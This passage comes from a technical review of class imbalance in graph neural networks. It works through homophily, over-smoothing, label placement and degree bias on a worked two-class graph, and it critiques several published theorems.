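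For two classes, $\lambda$ is also the graph's adjusted homophily, so the worked graph has an adjusted homophily of 0.31. In this case, adjusted homophily is the fraction of the distance between the classes that remains after one plain averaging step.

The GraphSB paper by Wang and colleagues has a theorem on "minority-class assimilation" with the same factor. It bounds the distance between the class centres after $\ell$ layers by a constant times $(s\lambda)^\ell$, where $s$ is the largest singular value of the weight matrix. For an example with the same $p/q$ and $\rho$ as the worked graph, the paper gives $\lambda \approx 0.313$, which is correct, but the derivation has errors. The paper defines one symbol as the majority's size and then uses it as the minority's. Its matrix of neighbour shares also divides each foreign share by the degree of the wrong class, giving 0.196 and 0.067 where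 the correct shares are 0.667 and 0.020. The product of the two entries is the same, and the eigenvalues are also unchanged. However, applying the printed matrix repeatedly would leave the minority's centre at 29% of the majority's value instead of bringing the centres together.

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) derived the factor for graph anomaly detection in *Generation is better than Modification*. They assumed that every node has the same degree and showed that averaging multiplies the distance between the class means by $|\lambda|$. In the worst case, the majority class has $h = 1$ and the minority class has $h = 0$, so every node has only majority neighbours and both classes end up with the same mean.

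They summarise this danger in a metric, class homophily variance, which for two classes is $(h_0 - h_1)^2/4$. It was above 0.1 in all four anomaly graphs they measured and below 0.04 in eight ordinary ones. But the metric depends on the difference between the two homophilies, while the theorem depends on their sum, so two classes with $h = 0.5$ each have a variance of 0 and are just as inseparable after averaging. They acknowledge this case but say it does not occur in the datasets they examined.

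### The degree a node needs

A smaller distance between the means is only harmful if the noise does not shrink enough to make up for it. Ma and colleagues worked out the trade-off for two classes of equal size. A linear classifier with its boundary halfway between the class means is less likely to misclassify a node after averaging than before if

$$d > \frac{(p+q)^2}{(p-q)^2}.$$

Averaging multiplies the distance to the boundary by $|\lambda|$ and the standard deviation of the noise by $1/\sqrt{d}$, so it helps a node when $|\lambda|\sqrt{d} > 1$, or equivalently $d > 1/\lambda^2$. With $p = 9q$ this threshold is about 1.6, so any node with at least two neighbours benefits. (The paper gives 1.23 for this case, but $10^2/8^2$ is 1.56.) The threshold grows without limit as $p$ approaches $q$.

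The same argument works for unequal classes, with $\lambda = h_{min} + h_{maj} - 1$ and the boundary still at the midpoint. At $p/q = 5$, the threshold is 2.25 neighbours if the classes are equal and 10.2 if $\rho = 10$. Imbalance raises the number of neighbours a node needs and, in the block model, also lowers the number a minority node has. In the worked graph, the majority's average degree is almost exactly at the threshold, and the minority's is less than a third of it.

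The average homophilies that Liu, Zheng and colleagues measured in anomaly-detection graphs imply thresholds of about 1.4 neighbours per node on Weibo, 4 on T-Finance, 260 on YelpChi and more than 20,000 on Reddit. These figures are rough because they assume that all nodes of a class have the same mix of neighbours, but they suggest that plain averaging destroys nearly all the class signal in some fraud graphs and very little in others.

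Wang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Heterophily for Graph Neural Networks*, extended the condition to any number of classes. For each pair of classes, they compute a gain from the distance between the two classes' neighbour shares, weighted by the square root of the degree. With two classes of equal degree, the gain is exactly $|\lambda|\sqrt{d}$. In tests on synthetic graphs of 1,000 nodes in five classes, they raised the average degree from 5 to 350 and found that, for one neighbour pattern, averaging hurt at low degree and helped at high degree.

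On real graphs the gain was a good guide at the extremes:

- On Cora it was between 1.4 and 1.8 for every pair of classes, and a GCN reached 90.0% accuracy against 77.7% for an MLP.
- On Actor, a graph of film actors, it never exceeded 0.04, and the GCN did worse than the MLP, with 30.3% against 35.0%.
- On Squirrel, a graph of Wikipedia pages, it was between 0.08 and 0.41, which should mean harm, but the GCN scored 60.7% and the MLP 36.6%.

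The paper attributes cases like Squirrel to correlations between features and edges, and suggests a threshold of about 0.2 instead of 1 for real data. That seems plausible, but it means the theory does not determine the break-even point on a real graph in advance.

Wang, Guo and colleagues also study nodes of one class that differ in their neighbour mix. They add random variation with variance $\delta^2$ to each node's mix and find that it acts like a loss of neighbours, dividing the effective degree by $1 + r\delta^2$. Because $r$ is proportional to the degree, the effective degree levels off as the degree grows, and extra neighbours eventually stop helping. By contrast, the variation from randomly drawing neighbours in the worked graph averages out with more neighbours.

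### What happens with more layers?

Repeating the step shrinks the distance between the class means by $\lambda$ each time. On the worked graph:

| Steps | Minority mean | Majority mean | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | +1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.06 |

Both class means converge on 0.94, the average of their starting points weighted by each class's share of edge ends. The minority class has only 3% of the edge ends, so its mean moves 97% of the way to the majority's starting point. If each class had half of the edge ends, both means would converge on 0.

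The loss of class differences in deep networks is known as over-smoothing. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *A Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Oversmoothing in Graph Neural Networks*, explain it by two competing effects: a harmful "mixing" effect, which brings the classes together, and a helpful "denoising" effect, which brings nodes of the same class together. In their model of two equal classes, mixing multiplies the gap between the class means by $(p-q)/(p+q)$ at every step. Denoising depends on reaching new nodes, because a message that a node has already received adds no information about its class.

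In a graph with short paths, repeated averaging soon has no new nodes to include. Wu and colleagues proved that this happens after at most on the order of $\log N/\log\log N$ steps for $N$ nodes, and that the noise variance never falls below $\sigma^2/N$. Since $\log N/\log\log N$ is below ten even for a million nodes, over-smoothing can start after only a few layers.

In the worked graph, the first step of plain averaging already shrinks the distance between the class means by a larger factor than the noise. A second step raises the minority's error from 33% to somewhat above 40%, because the distance between the means falls by more than two thirds and the noise by only about half. With five times as many edges, a second step still helps, lowering the minority's error from 7% to roughly 4%. The number of useful steps therefore depends on density in the same way as the usefulness of a single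 step.

One common remedy is to mix a fraction $\alpha$ of each node's original features back in at every step. The distance between the means then never falls below a fraction

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-(1-\alpha)\lambda}$$

of its starting value. With $\alpha = 0.1$ this is 25% for equal classes at $p/q = 5$, but only 14% for the worked graph. Wu and colleagues showed that this mixing also weakens the denoising. In their experiments it made deep networks more robust, but on large or strongly clustered graphs the best result was worse than that of plain averaging at its best depth.

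They also found that some of what looks like over-smoothing is a training problem. In theory, the learned weights scale signal and noise alike, so they should not matter. On Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed, shallow networks with learned weights in every layer matched those without them, but beyond ten layers they did much worse. A drop in accuracy with depth therefore does not by itself show that averaging has mixed the classes.

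Classes can remain separable even as their means converge. Wang, Guo and colleagues proved for equal-sized classes in fairly dense graphs that the distance between the classes can stay large relative to the remaining noise while both shrink toward zero. In their synthetic experiment, accuracy rose over the first few averaging steps and stayed high until close to step 50, when the differences became too small for 64-bit numbers to represent. *Analysis of Corrected Graph Convolutions* (2024) reaches a similar result for two classes with a modified averaging step, which improves classification up to a saturation point and does no harm afterwards. Both results require enough edges for the noise to average out, and a small, sparsely linked class is the least likely to have them.

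### The signal-to-noise account

The calculations so far assume a block model and a linear network. *Limits of message passing for node classification* (Rubin, Loomba and Jones, 2025) gives a more general account that applies to individual nodes in any graph. It splits each node's features into a signal common to its class, a global shift common to all nodes, and noise specific to the node. The signal-to-noise ratio of a representation is the variance from the class signals divided by the variance from the global shift and the noise.

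How much each part of the input features affects a node's representation depends on the network's sensitivity to that part, meaning how strongly the representation responds to a small change in the inputs. Signal sensitivity is the response when the features of all nodes in a class change together. Noise sensitivity is the response when each node's features change independently, and global sensitivity is the response when all nodes' features change together. All three depend on the graph, the labels and the weights, but not on the feature values.

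For a linear network they have a simple form. Let $a_{ij}$ be the total weight with which node $j$'s features reach node $i$ after all layers. Up to a factor for the learned weights, which cancels in the ratio, the three sensitivities are

$$S_i = \sum_c \Big(\sum_{j \in c} a_{ij}\Big)^2, \qquad N_i = \sum_j a_{ij}^2, \qquad T_i = \Big(\sum_j a_{ij}\Big)^2,$$

where $c$ runs over the classes. Message passing improves on the ratio in the raw features if

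$$S_i > w N_i + (1-w)T_i,$$

where $w$ is the share of the non-class variance that is specific to single nodes. Averaging can remove node-specific noise but not a shift that all nodes share.

On the worked graph, one plain averaging step gives a minority node $S = (1/3)^2 + (2/3)^2 = 0.56$, $N = 1/3$ and $T = 1$, so the condition holds only if more than two thirds of the noise is node-specific. For a majority node, with $S = 0.96$ and $N = 0.10$, the share only has to exceed about 4%. Averaging is therefore much safer for the majority by this criterion too.

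Rubin and colleagues tested the condition on synthetic graphs with 500 nodes, two classes of equal size and an average degree of 10. The condition correctly predicted for 80% to 90% of nodes whether a two-layer GCN would beat a network that ignores the graph. On real graphs, the average ratio rose with GCN accuracy, except on Chameleon and Squirrel, which have known data problems such as duplicate nodes.

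They then bound the signal sensitivity by a property of the graph. For networks in which a message depends only on its sender, including GCNs, the average signal sensitivity cannot exceed a limit set by higher-order homophily. This measures how strongly nodes of the same class are connected through paths of a given length, and for a GCN with $\ell$ layers the relevant length is $2\ell$. For two equal classes with edge homophily $h$, it is approximately

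$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}(2h-1)^{2\ell}.$$

The factor $2h - 1$ is $\lambda$ for equal classes. *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026) uses the same two effects, a signal scaled by $2h-1$ and noise variance scaled by $1/d$, to derive how far a network's confidence differs from its accuracy on a shifted graph. The bound is lowest at $h = 0.5$ and equally high at $h = 0$ and $h = 1$, which fits the observation that GCNs can do well on strongly heterophilic graphs.

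Higher-order homophily can be low for two reasons. In underreaching, nodes of the right class are too far away for their messages to arrive within the network's depth. In oversquashing, the messages arrive, but over too few paths among too many others, so each has little weight. Rubin and colleagues separate the two by writing the expected weight between two nodes as a sum over distances, where each term is the probability that the nodes are that distance apart multiplied by the expected weight at that distance.

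In the worked graph, the minority class's main problem is that so few of its members are within reach. An average minority node has about 1.4 other minority nodes and 22 majority nodes exactly two links away. After two averaging steps, each of those minority nodes has an average weight of 0.089, and each of the majority nodes 0.040. A minority message is therefore more than twice as strong as a majority message, but there are sixteen times as many majority messages, so 88% of the representation comes from the majority class.

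This is also an objection to the "information dilution" theorem of the GraphSB paper, which shows that a path's weight shrinks with its length, and faster when the majority has a higher degree. By the paper's formulas, each step on the worked graph cuts the average path's weight by 88% but multiplies the number of paths by 9.5, so the total weight hardly changes. The effect on the minority depends on which class the paths lead to, and the theorem does not account for this.

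The signal-to-noise ratio has a related limitation, which matters more for unequal classes than for the equal ones in the paper's experiments. $S_i$ counts any coherent class signal, whether or not it comes from the node's own class. On the worked graph, a minority node's $S$ rises from 0.56 after one step to $0.12^2 + 0.88^2 = 0.78$ after two, because its representation has become almost entirely a majority signal. For a minority node, a high ratio can therefore mean a clean representation of the wrong class, so the ratio needs to be read together with the distance between the class means.

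## How do the training labels move the decision boundary?

The error rates in the previous section came from a boundary that gives both classes equal weight. Ordinary training instead gives each labelled node equal weight, so a class with ten times as many labels counts ten times as much. This moves the boundary toward the minority class. The positions of the labelled nodes in the graph can also move it, in either direction.

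### The majority's share of the loss

The usual training objective is the cross-entropy loss. It takes the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to each labelled node's true class, then averages these values. A probability of 0.9 gives a value of 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30.

Training lowers the loss by changing each weight in the direction opposite to its gradient. With two classes, the simplest weight to follow is a constant $b$ that the network adds to every node's score for the majority class. Raising $b$ moves the boundary toward the minority. Its gradient is

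$$\frac{\partial\,\text{loss}}{\partial b} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{L}|}\left(\sum_{v \in \text{min}} e_v - \sum_{v \in \text{maj}} e_v\right),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the set of labelled nodes, the two sums run over its minority and majority members, and $e_v$ is the probability that the network gives to the wrong class for node $v$.

Suppose 10 minority nodes and 100 majority nodes have labels, and an untrained network gives both classes a probability of 0.5 everywhere. The total probability on the wrong class is then 5 for the labelled minority nodes and 50 for the labelled majority nodes, so training raises the constant $b$, which makes the majority class more likely. Training stops raising $b$ only when the two totals are equal. The average labelled minority node then has ten times as much probability on the wrong class as the average labelled majority node. The totals are equal at any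 minimum of the loss, for any network with such a constant, unless the training objective also penalises large values of $b$.

This mechanism underlies a common explanation of majority-class bias. In *GraphSMOTE* (2021), which proposes adding synthetic minority nodes, Zhao, Zhang and Wang write that majority classes can dominate the loss, so that trained networks assign too many nodes to them. Wang, Aggarwal and Derr make the same point about the gradient in *Distance-wise Prototypical Graph Neural Network for Imbalanced Node Classification* (2021).

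The GraphSB paper by Wang and colleagues states this as a theorem on "gradient dominance": the expected gradient of a minority node, divided by that of a majority node, is proportional to $1/\rho$, which gives 1/10 for the worked graph. The result is much weaker than it looks, because it compares class totals rather than individual nodes and does not depend on the graph's structure. The proof gives both classes the same path weights and the same number of reachable nodes, multiplies these by the class shares $1/(\rho+1)$ and $\rho/(\rho+1)$, and divides, so everything cancels except the numbers of nodes in each class. It also assumes that path weights do not depend on degree, although in a GCN they do.

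The theorem also does not account for how wrong each prediction currently is. At the start of training, when every $e_v$ is 0.5, each node contributes equally to the gradient with respect to $b$, so the majority class's total contribution is $\rho$ times the minority's. At the end, the class totals are equal, and the average minority node contributes $\rho$ times as much as the average majority node. The majority therefore dominates the gradient mainly early in training, and its lasting effect is on where the boundary settles.

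### The worked graph with proportional labels

Suppose the labels in the worked graph are in proportion to class size, and there are enough of them for the classifier to learn both classes' distributions. The loss is then lowest when the boundary lies where a node is equally likely to belong to either class. Since there are ten majority nodes for each minority node, the minority's bell curve is ten times as high as the majority's at that point.

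Before averaging, the curves have means of −1 and +1 and a variance of 1, and the ratio of their heights at $x$ is $e^{-2x}$. This ratio equals 10 at $x = -\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 10 = -1.15$. The boundary has moved past the minority mean, so more than half of the minority nodes are on the wrong side. The table shows the same calculation after one step of plain neighbour averaging.

| | Boundary | Minority error | Majority error | Error over all nodes |
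|---|---|---|---|---|
| No averaging | −1.15 | 56% | 1.6% | 6.5% |
| One step, worked graph | 0.20 | 59% | 0.8% | 6.1% |
| One step, five times the edges | 0.59 | 16% | 0.4% | 1.8% |

On the worked graph, averaging raises the minority's error slightly and halves the majority's, so overall accuracy improves.

With an equally weighted boundary, the minority class's error was 16% before averaging and 33% after. Proportional labels raise the error after averaging by 26 percentage points to 59%, so most of that 59% is present even with equal weighting. Without averaging, proportional labels add 40 points, more than averaging adds with either boundary. This added error comes from the label counts, not the class sizes, so giving each class the same number of labels on the same graph would return the boundary to roughly its equally weighted position.

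Proportional labels also reduce the number of edges the graph needs before averaging helps the minority, from about 2.8 times that of the worked graph with equal weights to 1.14 times. Fewer edges are enough because the minority's error without averaging is already so high with proportional labels.

After averaging, the majority's representations have a standard deviation of 0.31, compared with 0.58 for the minority's. This tighter clustering lets the classifier place nearly all majority nodes correctly. It also reduces errors on the minority, because the boundary can stay closer to the majority. If the majority's representations were as spread out as the minority's, the best boundary would lie at −0.58 and 94% of minority nodes would be on the wrong side.

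*GraphSHA* (2023), another paper on synthetic minority nodes, calls the shrinking of the minority's region the squeezed minority problem. The figures here are for an idealised case. A real classifier estimates both distributions from a limited number of labels, and a linear classifier could not match the two unequal spreads exactly.

### How far does a label's influence reach?

The calculation treats all labelled nodes of a class as interchangeable. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Topology-Imbalance Learning for Semi-Supervised Node Classification*, argue that their positions in the graph matter too. They call unequal numbers of labels "quantity imbalance" and unequal positions "topology imbalance", and they analyse both with label propagation, an older method that ignores node features and spreads the labels themselves along the edges:

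$$Y = \alpha\left(I - (1-\alpha)A'\right)^{-1}Y^0 = \alpha\sum_{k \ge 0}(1-\alpha)^k A'^k\,Y^0.$$

$Y^0$ has one row per node and one column per class. Each labelled node has a 1 in the column for its class, and all other entries are zero. $A'$ is the adjacency matrix, with each edge weighted by the degrees of its two endpoints, much as in a GCN. Each multiplication by $A'$ moves the labels one edge further, and the restart probability $\alpha$ determines how quickly their weight decreases. With $\alpha = 0.15$, labels that have travelled $k$ edges get a weight of $0.15 \cdot 0.85^k$. The method assigns each node to the class with the largest entry in its row of $Y$.

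The matrix that multiplies $Y^0$ is the personalised PageRank matrix $P$. Apart from a correction for degree, its entry $P_{ij}$ is the probability that a random walk from node $i$, stopping with probability $\alpha$ at every step, ends at node $j$. Chen and colleagues interpret $P_{ij}$ as the influence of one node on another. The influence boundary is the line in the graph where the most influential class changes.

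We can calculate the influence on an average unlabelled node in the worked graph by setting $\alpha = 0.15$, giving every node the expected degree for its class, and treating each step of the walk as a new random draw.

| Labelled nodes (minority, majority) | Majority's share of influence on a minority node | Majority's share of influence on a majority node |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 100 | 84% | 95% |
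| 10, 10 | 35% | 66% |

When the training labels are proportional to class size, the average minority node falls well on the majority's side of the decision boundary. The average node of each class falls on the correct side, by a similar margin, when the classes have equal numbers of labels.

Chen and colleagues show examples of the influence boundary moving in either direction. When they picked training nodes uniformly at random, the large class had more labels and the boundary moved into the small class. When they picked the same number from each class, the boundary moved into the large class. They explain this reversal by saying that a small class is more likely to have labelled nodes close to the class boundary, where their influence spreads into the other class.

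In the worked graph, with 20 labels in each class, the labelled minority nodes have 20 × 2 = 40 links to majority nodes, while the labelled majority nodes have only 20 × 0.2 = 4 links to minority nodes. Both figures are 4% of the class receiving the links, but ten times as many majority nodes are exposed to a label from the other class. If this spillover caused half of these majority nodes to be misclassified, the 20 wrong nodes would noticeably lower the F1 score of the minority class, which has only 100 true members.

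The reversal is plausible, but Chen and colleagues illustrate it with a single example and do not count how often it occurs. It also concerns label propagation and may not carry over to a GCN. A GCN passes features along the edges, not labels. The labels affect only the weights, which all nodes share, so a GCN can classify a node that has no labelled nodes nearby. Chen and colleagues justify extending the result to GCNs by showing that the two methods make very similar predictions on Cora. The similarity is probably weaker on graphs whose features are more informative than their edges.

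### The Totoro score

To measure how close a labelled node lies to the class boundary, Chen and colleagues compute a score they call Totoro:

$$T_v = \sum_x P_{vx}\sum_{j \ne y_v} m_j(x), \qquad m_j(x) = \frac{\sum_{i \in \mathcal{L}_j} P_{ix}}{|\mathcal{L}_j|}.$$

Here $y_v$ is the class of $v$, $\mathcal{L}_j$ is the set of labelled nodes in class $j$, and $m_j(x)$ is their average influence at node $x$. The score is the expected sum of $m_j(x)$ over all classes $j \neq y_v$, where $x$ is the node at which a random walk from $v$ ends.

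For example, suppose the walk from $v$ ends in three areas with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the other class's average influence there is 0.01, 0.05 and 0.20. The score is 0.005 + 0.015 + 0.04 = 0.06. If the probabilities were 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, the score would be about 0.026, so $v$ would be farther from the boundary. Dividing by $|\mathcal{L}_j|$ removes the effect of the number of labels, so the score measures only position.

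The conflict of a training set is the sum of the scores of its labelled nodes. Over 50 randomly selected training sets, conflict had a correlation of −0.618 with the performance of a GCN. This corresponds to 38% of the variance, a large share given that the sets differed only in which nodes had labels. The result supports the idea that the position of labels matters for overall performance. Chen and colleagues used a single performance score for the whole graph, so the correlation does not show which class loses accuracy when labels are badly placed. Their method, ReNode, uses the node scores to give training nodes different weights.

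### Nodes that only foreign labels reach

Liu and colleagues, whose theorem on foreign neighbours appeared earlier, have a second theorem on labels. "Distant message passing" is their term for the situation of a node that has labelled nodes within $k$ links, but none from its own class. Unlike Totoro, it applies to all nodes and not only to labelled ones. If $\delta_{min}$ and $\delta_{maj}$ are the probabilities of this for the two classes, the theorem gives

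$$\frac{\delta_{min}}{\delta_{maj}} \approx \frac{1-r_{min}}{1-r_{maj}}\,e^{(\rho-1)\beta},$$

where $r$ is the labelled share of each class and $\beta$ is, as before, the expected number of own-class neighbours of a minority node. The exponent $(\rho - 1)\beta$ is the difference between a majority node's and a minority node's number of own-class neighbours. In the worked graph it is 10 − 1 = 9, which gives a ratio of about 8,100.

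Liu and colleagues conclude that labelling more minority nodes can hardly remove the disadvantage. They calculate that Cora's smallest class would need a labelled share above $1 - 5.05 \times 10^{-8}$, which in practice means labelling every node in the class.

The ratio of 20 million depends on an implausible value of $\beta$. It requires an exponent of about 16.8, and because Cora's largest class is about 4.5 times the size of its smallest, $\beta$ would have to be about 4.7. Nodes in the largest class would then have about 21 own-class neighbours each, but the average degree in Cora is only 3.9. If they had 3.9 own-class neighbours, the same formula would give a ratio of about 21.

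The theorem also relies on an approximation that fails when labels are scarce. The probability of having no *labelled* own-class node within reach becomes, in the proof, the probability of having no own-class neighbour at all. These are close if most nodes have labels and far apart if few do. The proof also contains the expression for two hops before this step, and we can evaluate it on the worked graph:

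| Labelled nodes (minority, majority) | Ratio from the theorem | Ratio before the approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 100 | 8,100 | 13,500 |
| 1, 10 | 8,100 | 130 |
| 10, 10 | 7,400 | 11 |

Liu and colleagues are right that minority nodes are more often out of reach of labelled nodes in their own class, but extra minority labels help far more than their theorem implies. Raising the number of labelled minority nodes from 1 to 10 reduces the ratio from 130 to 11, while the theorem predicts almost no change.

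The measured probabilities on PubMed were 0.040 for a minority class and 0.004 for a majority class. Accuracy was lower for the affected nodes, especially in the minority class. But only 4% of minority nodes were affected, so this mechanism cannot explain most of the minority class's errors on PubMed. The ambivalent neighbourhoods of the first theorem are far more common.

### Communities as barriers

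A label can also fail to reach nodes of its own class because the class is split into several communities, groups with dense links inside and few links between them. *The interplay between communities and homophily in semi-supervised classification* tested this on real graphs by randomly reconnecting the edges inside each class while keeping every node's degree. This left homophily nearly unchanged but broke up the communities within each class.

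The accuracy of graph neural networks rose on all four homophilic citation graphs, and the classes overlapped less in the first layer of a trained GCN than they did on the original graphs. Changes to the community structure made little difference on four graphs with low homophily, where the networks did no better than a classifier that ignores the graph.

The researchers conclude that small communities slow the spread of information within a class. Their result is consistent with that explanation, but also with a simpler one. After rewiring, a node averages over a random sample of its class instead of a group of similar nodes, which should bring its representation closer to the class mean even if labels play no part.

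The experiment used 20 training labels per class and reported accuracy over all nodes, so it does not test imbalance. It is still relevant to small classes, because a class with fewer labels is more likely to have a community with none. Suppose a class has five equally large communities. If 20 of its nodes are labelled at random, the chance that a given community has no labels is $0.8^{20}$, about 1%. With two labelled nodes, as in common benchmarks where the majority classes have 20, the chance is $0.8^2 = 64\%$.

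### Memorised neighbourhoods

With so few labels, the network may also overfit, learning details of the training examples that do not carry over to other nodes. Park, Song and Yang proposed in *GraphENS* that a major cause of poor minority performance is overfitting to the neighbours of the minority's training nodes.

Message passing gives the network more of these details to learn. If a class has two labelled papers with four neighbours each, the network trains repeatedly on the same ten or so papers for that class. Cora has 1,433 word features, so some words almost certainly occur in those ten papers and rarely elsewhere. The network can reach a low loss by giving these words a large weight, even though they have little to do with the topic. The balance condition on $b$ does not prevent this, because both sums are nearly zero once the network fits every label.

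Even a simple classifier would have trouble estimating the minority mean from two labelled nodes. In the worked graph, the minority's representations have a standard deviation of 0.58 after one averaging step, so the mean of two labelled nodes has a standard error of 0.41, while the distance between the two class means is only 0.63. For the majority, the mean of 20 labelled nodes has a standard error of 0.07, so the classifier can locate the majority much more precisely than the minority.

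In *Memorization in Graph Neural Networks*, Jamadandi, Xu and colleagues (2025) measure memorisation directly by comparing networks trained with and without a given node's label. They count the node as memorised if its label raises the predicted probability of its true class by more than 0.5. To save computation, they add or remove labels in groups instead of one at a time.

They applied this to synthetic versions of Cora with homophily levels of 0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 1. The share of memorised nodes fell as homophily rose, reaching zero at 1. At low homophily, the network kept adapting to the graph's structure during training even though that structure was uninformative, and memorisation increased. Nodes were also more likely to be memorised if their labels disagreed with those of nodes with similar features.

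This suggests that networks memorise minority nodes more often, since those nodes usually have lower local homophily. But Jamadandi and colleagues varied the homophily of whole graphs, not of individual classes. They also measured memorisation of a node's own label, whereas Park, Song and Yang's hypothesis is about memorisation of its neighbours.

*TAM* (Song, Park and Yang, 2022), a later paper by the same three researchers, is closer to the hypothesis. It describes a side effect of overfitting in which the network becomes too confident that the neighbours of labelled minority nodes also belong to the minority. The researchers trained GCNs on CiteSeer and on Wisconsin, a heterophilic graph of web pages, with ten times as many labels in majority classes as in minority classes. Each network used one of three methods that compensate for scarce minority labels, such as giving them more weight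 in the loss.

They then looked at majority nodes next to labelled minority nodes that had unusually many links to some other class. With all three methods on both graphs, the networks wrongly assigned these majority nodes to a minority class much more often than majority nodes on average. This resembles Chen and colleagues' reversal on a small scale. Compensation moves the boundary into the majority class, mostly around badly placed minority labels.

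However, part of the difference would appear even without any overfitting, because averaging mixes minority features into the representations of majority nodes next to minority nodes. Each of these nodes has at least one foreign neighbour, whereas 82% of all majority nodes in the worked graph have none.

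## Which nodes do trained networks misclassify?

Trained networks make more errors on nodes of small classes, on nodes with few links and on nodes with unusual neighbourhoods, and these are often the same nodes. Most of the evidence is observational. Researchers train a network, group the test nodes by some property and compare the groups' error rates, which shows where the errors occur but not which property causes them.

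### Errors by class

Liu and colleagues, whose 2024 theorems on foreign neighbours and unreachable labels appeared earlier, also trained a GCN on PubMed and compared its accuracy on a minority and a majority class. They start with 20 labelled nodes per class and create minority classes by removing labels from half of the classes (rounded down). In the main experiments, each majority class ends up with ten times as many labelled nodes as each minority class. PubMed has three classes, so one keeps two labelled nodes and the other two keep 20.

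The PubMed ratios of foreign to own-class neighbours given earlier (1.357 for the minority class and 0.179 for the majority class) correspond to local homophilies of about 0.42 and 0.85. Removing labels does not change any node's neighbours, so this difference was already in the graph.

Accuracy fell as the share of neighbours from other classes rose, especially in the minority class. Most of the harm occurred in a small fraction of minority nodes, those with at least as many neighbours from other classes as from their own, or with only labels from other classes within reach. This is consistent with a ratio of 1.357 for the whole class only if a few nodes have many of the neighbours from other classes.

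The same paper has results for plain GCNs at two label ratios. Only the labels change between the two columns, not the graph or the features.

| Graph | Balanced accuracy, label ratio 10 | Balanced accuracy, label ratio 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Cora | 61.6% | 52.7% |
| CiteSeer | 37.6% | 34.2% |
| PubMed | 64.2% | 60.8% |
| Coauthor CS | 75.4% | 65.3% |
| Coauthor Physics | 80.1% | 67.7% |

Performance drops by 3 to 12 percentage points when each minority class has one labelled node instead of two, so the number of labels itself matters.

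The effect of neighbours from other classes is harder to isolate. Liu and colleagues measure accuracy separately for each class, so neither class size nor label count can explain why accuracy falls within a class. But a paper on one type of diabetes that mostly cites papers on another type may also have an unusual abstract. A network that ignored the citations might misclassify it too, and a comparison within a single GCN cannot rule this out.

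### Errors by degree

Degree bias, the tendency of graph neural networks to do better on nodes with many neighbours, has a larger literature. *Theoretical and Empirical Insights into the Origins of Degree Bias* (Subramonian, Kang and Sun, 2024) reviews 38 papers on it and finds eleven explanations. In 21 of the papers, the bias is attributed to low-degree nodes having neighbourhoods with too little information or too much noise. Two papers attribute it to the higher homophily of high-degree nodes, and only one to class imbalance among the low-degree training nodes. Some explanations contradict each other. Three papers hold that the representations of high-degree nodes cluster more tightly or are easier to separate, while another holds that they vary more. Only three of the 38 derive a theoretical link between a node's degree and its error.

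Subramonian and colleagues set out to supply that link. Let $z$ be the score a network gives to some wrong class minus the score it gives to the true class, so that the network prefers the wrong class when $z > 0$. If $z$ is negative on average, then

$$P(z > 0) \le \frac{1}{1+R}, \qquad R = \frac{(\mathbb{E}[z])^2}{\mathrm{Var}[z]}.$$

A node whose average $z$ lies two standard deviations below zero has $R = 4$, so its error is at most 20%. (With Gaussian noise it would be about 2%, so the bound is loose.) For a linear network with $L$ layers that takes plain averages, they then show that

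$$R \ge \frac{\left(\sum_{l=0}^{L} g_l\right)^2}{M(L+1)\sum_{l=0}^{L} c_l}.$$

Here $g_l$ is the average contribution to $z$ from the nodes reached by a random walk of $l$ steps. It is strongly negative when those nodes look like the node's own class, so it depends heavily on homophily. The collision probability $c_l$ is the chance that two such walks end at the same node, so it is higher when a node draws on fewer distinct neighbours. For one step it is $1/d$. $M$ is an upper limit on the variance that a single node's features contribute. Degree enters the formula directly through $c_l$, and indirectly through $g_l$ if high-degree nodes have higher homophily.

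The worked graph shows how much these two routes can differ in size. Suppose a network adds a node's own feature to the mean of its neighbours' features and predicts the majority class if the sum is positive. As before, the features have means of −1 and +1 and a variance of 1.

| | Minority node | Majority node |
|---|---|---|
| Degree | 3 | 10.2 |
| $(g_0 + g_1)^2$ | 0.44 | 3.84 |
| $c_0 + c_1$ | 1.33 | 1.10 |
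| Upper bound on the error | 86% | 36% |
| Exact error with Gaussian noise | 28% | 3% |

The homophily term differs between the classes by a factor of almost nine, while the collision term differs by only a fifth. Giving the minority nodes only the majority's degree would lower their error from 28% to 26%, while giving them only the majority's homophily would lower it to about 4.5%. Degree would matter more in a network that gave a node's own feature less weight, because the noise in that feature does not shrink as the number of neighbours grows.

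Subramonian and colleagues proved that an upper bound on the probability of misclassification tends to be lower for high-degree nodes, though they summarise the result as a proof about the probability itself. The theorem requires $z$ to be negative on average, so it excludes any node that averaging has moved to the wrong side of the boundary. If averaging covers only neighbours and the boundary is at 0, this would exclude the average minority node in the worked graph.

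The weights that a network gives to neighbours change the picture. Subramonian and colleagues compare three kinds:

- With plain averages, low-degree and high-degree nodes with similar homophily have the same expected representation, but those of low-degree nodes vary more.
- With the symmetric weights of a GCN, a representation grows roughly with the square root of the node's degree. Low-degree nodes then lie closer to the decision boundary but vary less. The mean and the standard deviation grow by about the same factor, so $R$ hardly changes.
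- With attention, where the network learns the weights, they expect the result for plain averages to carry over if the network pays less attention to low-degree nodes.

This partly reconciles the contradictory explanations, because the representations of high-degree nodes can vary less than those of low-degree nodes under plain averaging and more under GCN weights, while low-degree nodes are at a disadvantage in both cases.

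With GCN weights, the loss on low-degree nodes also tends to fall more slowly, because the theorem's limit on how much one training step can change a node's loss is proportional to the square root of the node's degree. On CiteSeer, the loss curves for the 100 lowest-degree and 100 highest-degree nodes overlapped for about the first 20 epochs with plain averages and attention, but not with GCN weights. The delay matters mainly when training is short, because all three kinds of network eventually reached their maximum training accuracy, often close to 100%.

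In tests of the theory on eight real graphs, test loss generally fell as degree rose in the homophilic graphs. It did not fall consistently in the heterophilic Wikipedia graphs Chameleon and Squirrel, where high-degree nodes are surrounded by nodes of other classes. Having many neighbours seems to help mainly when they belong to the node's own class.

### Distance from the training nodes

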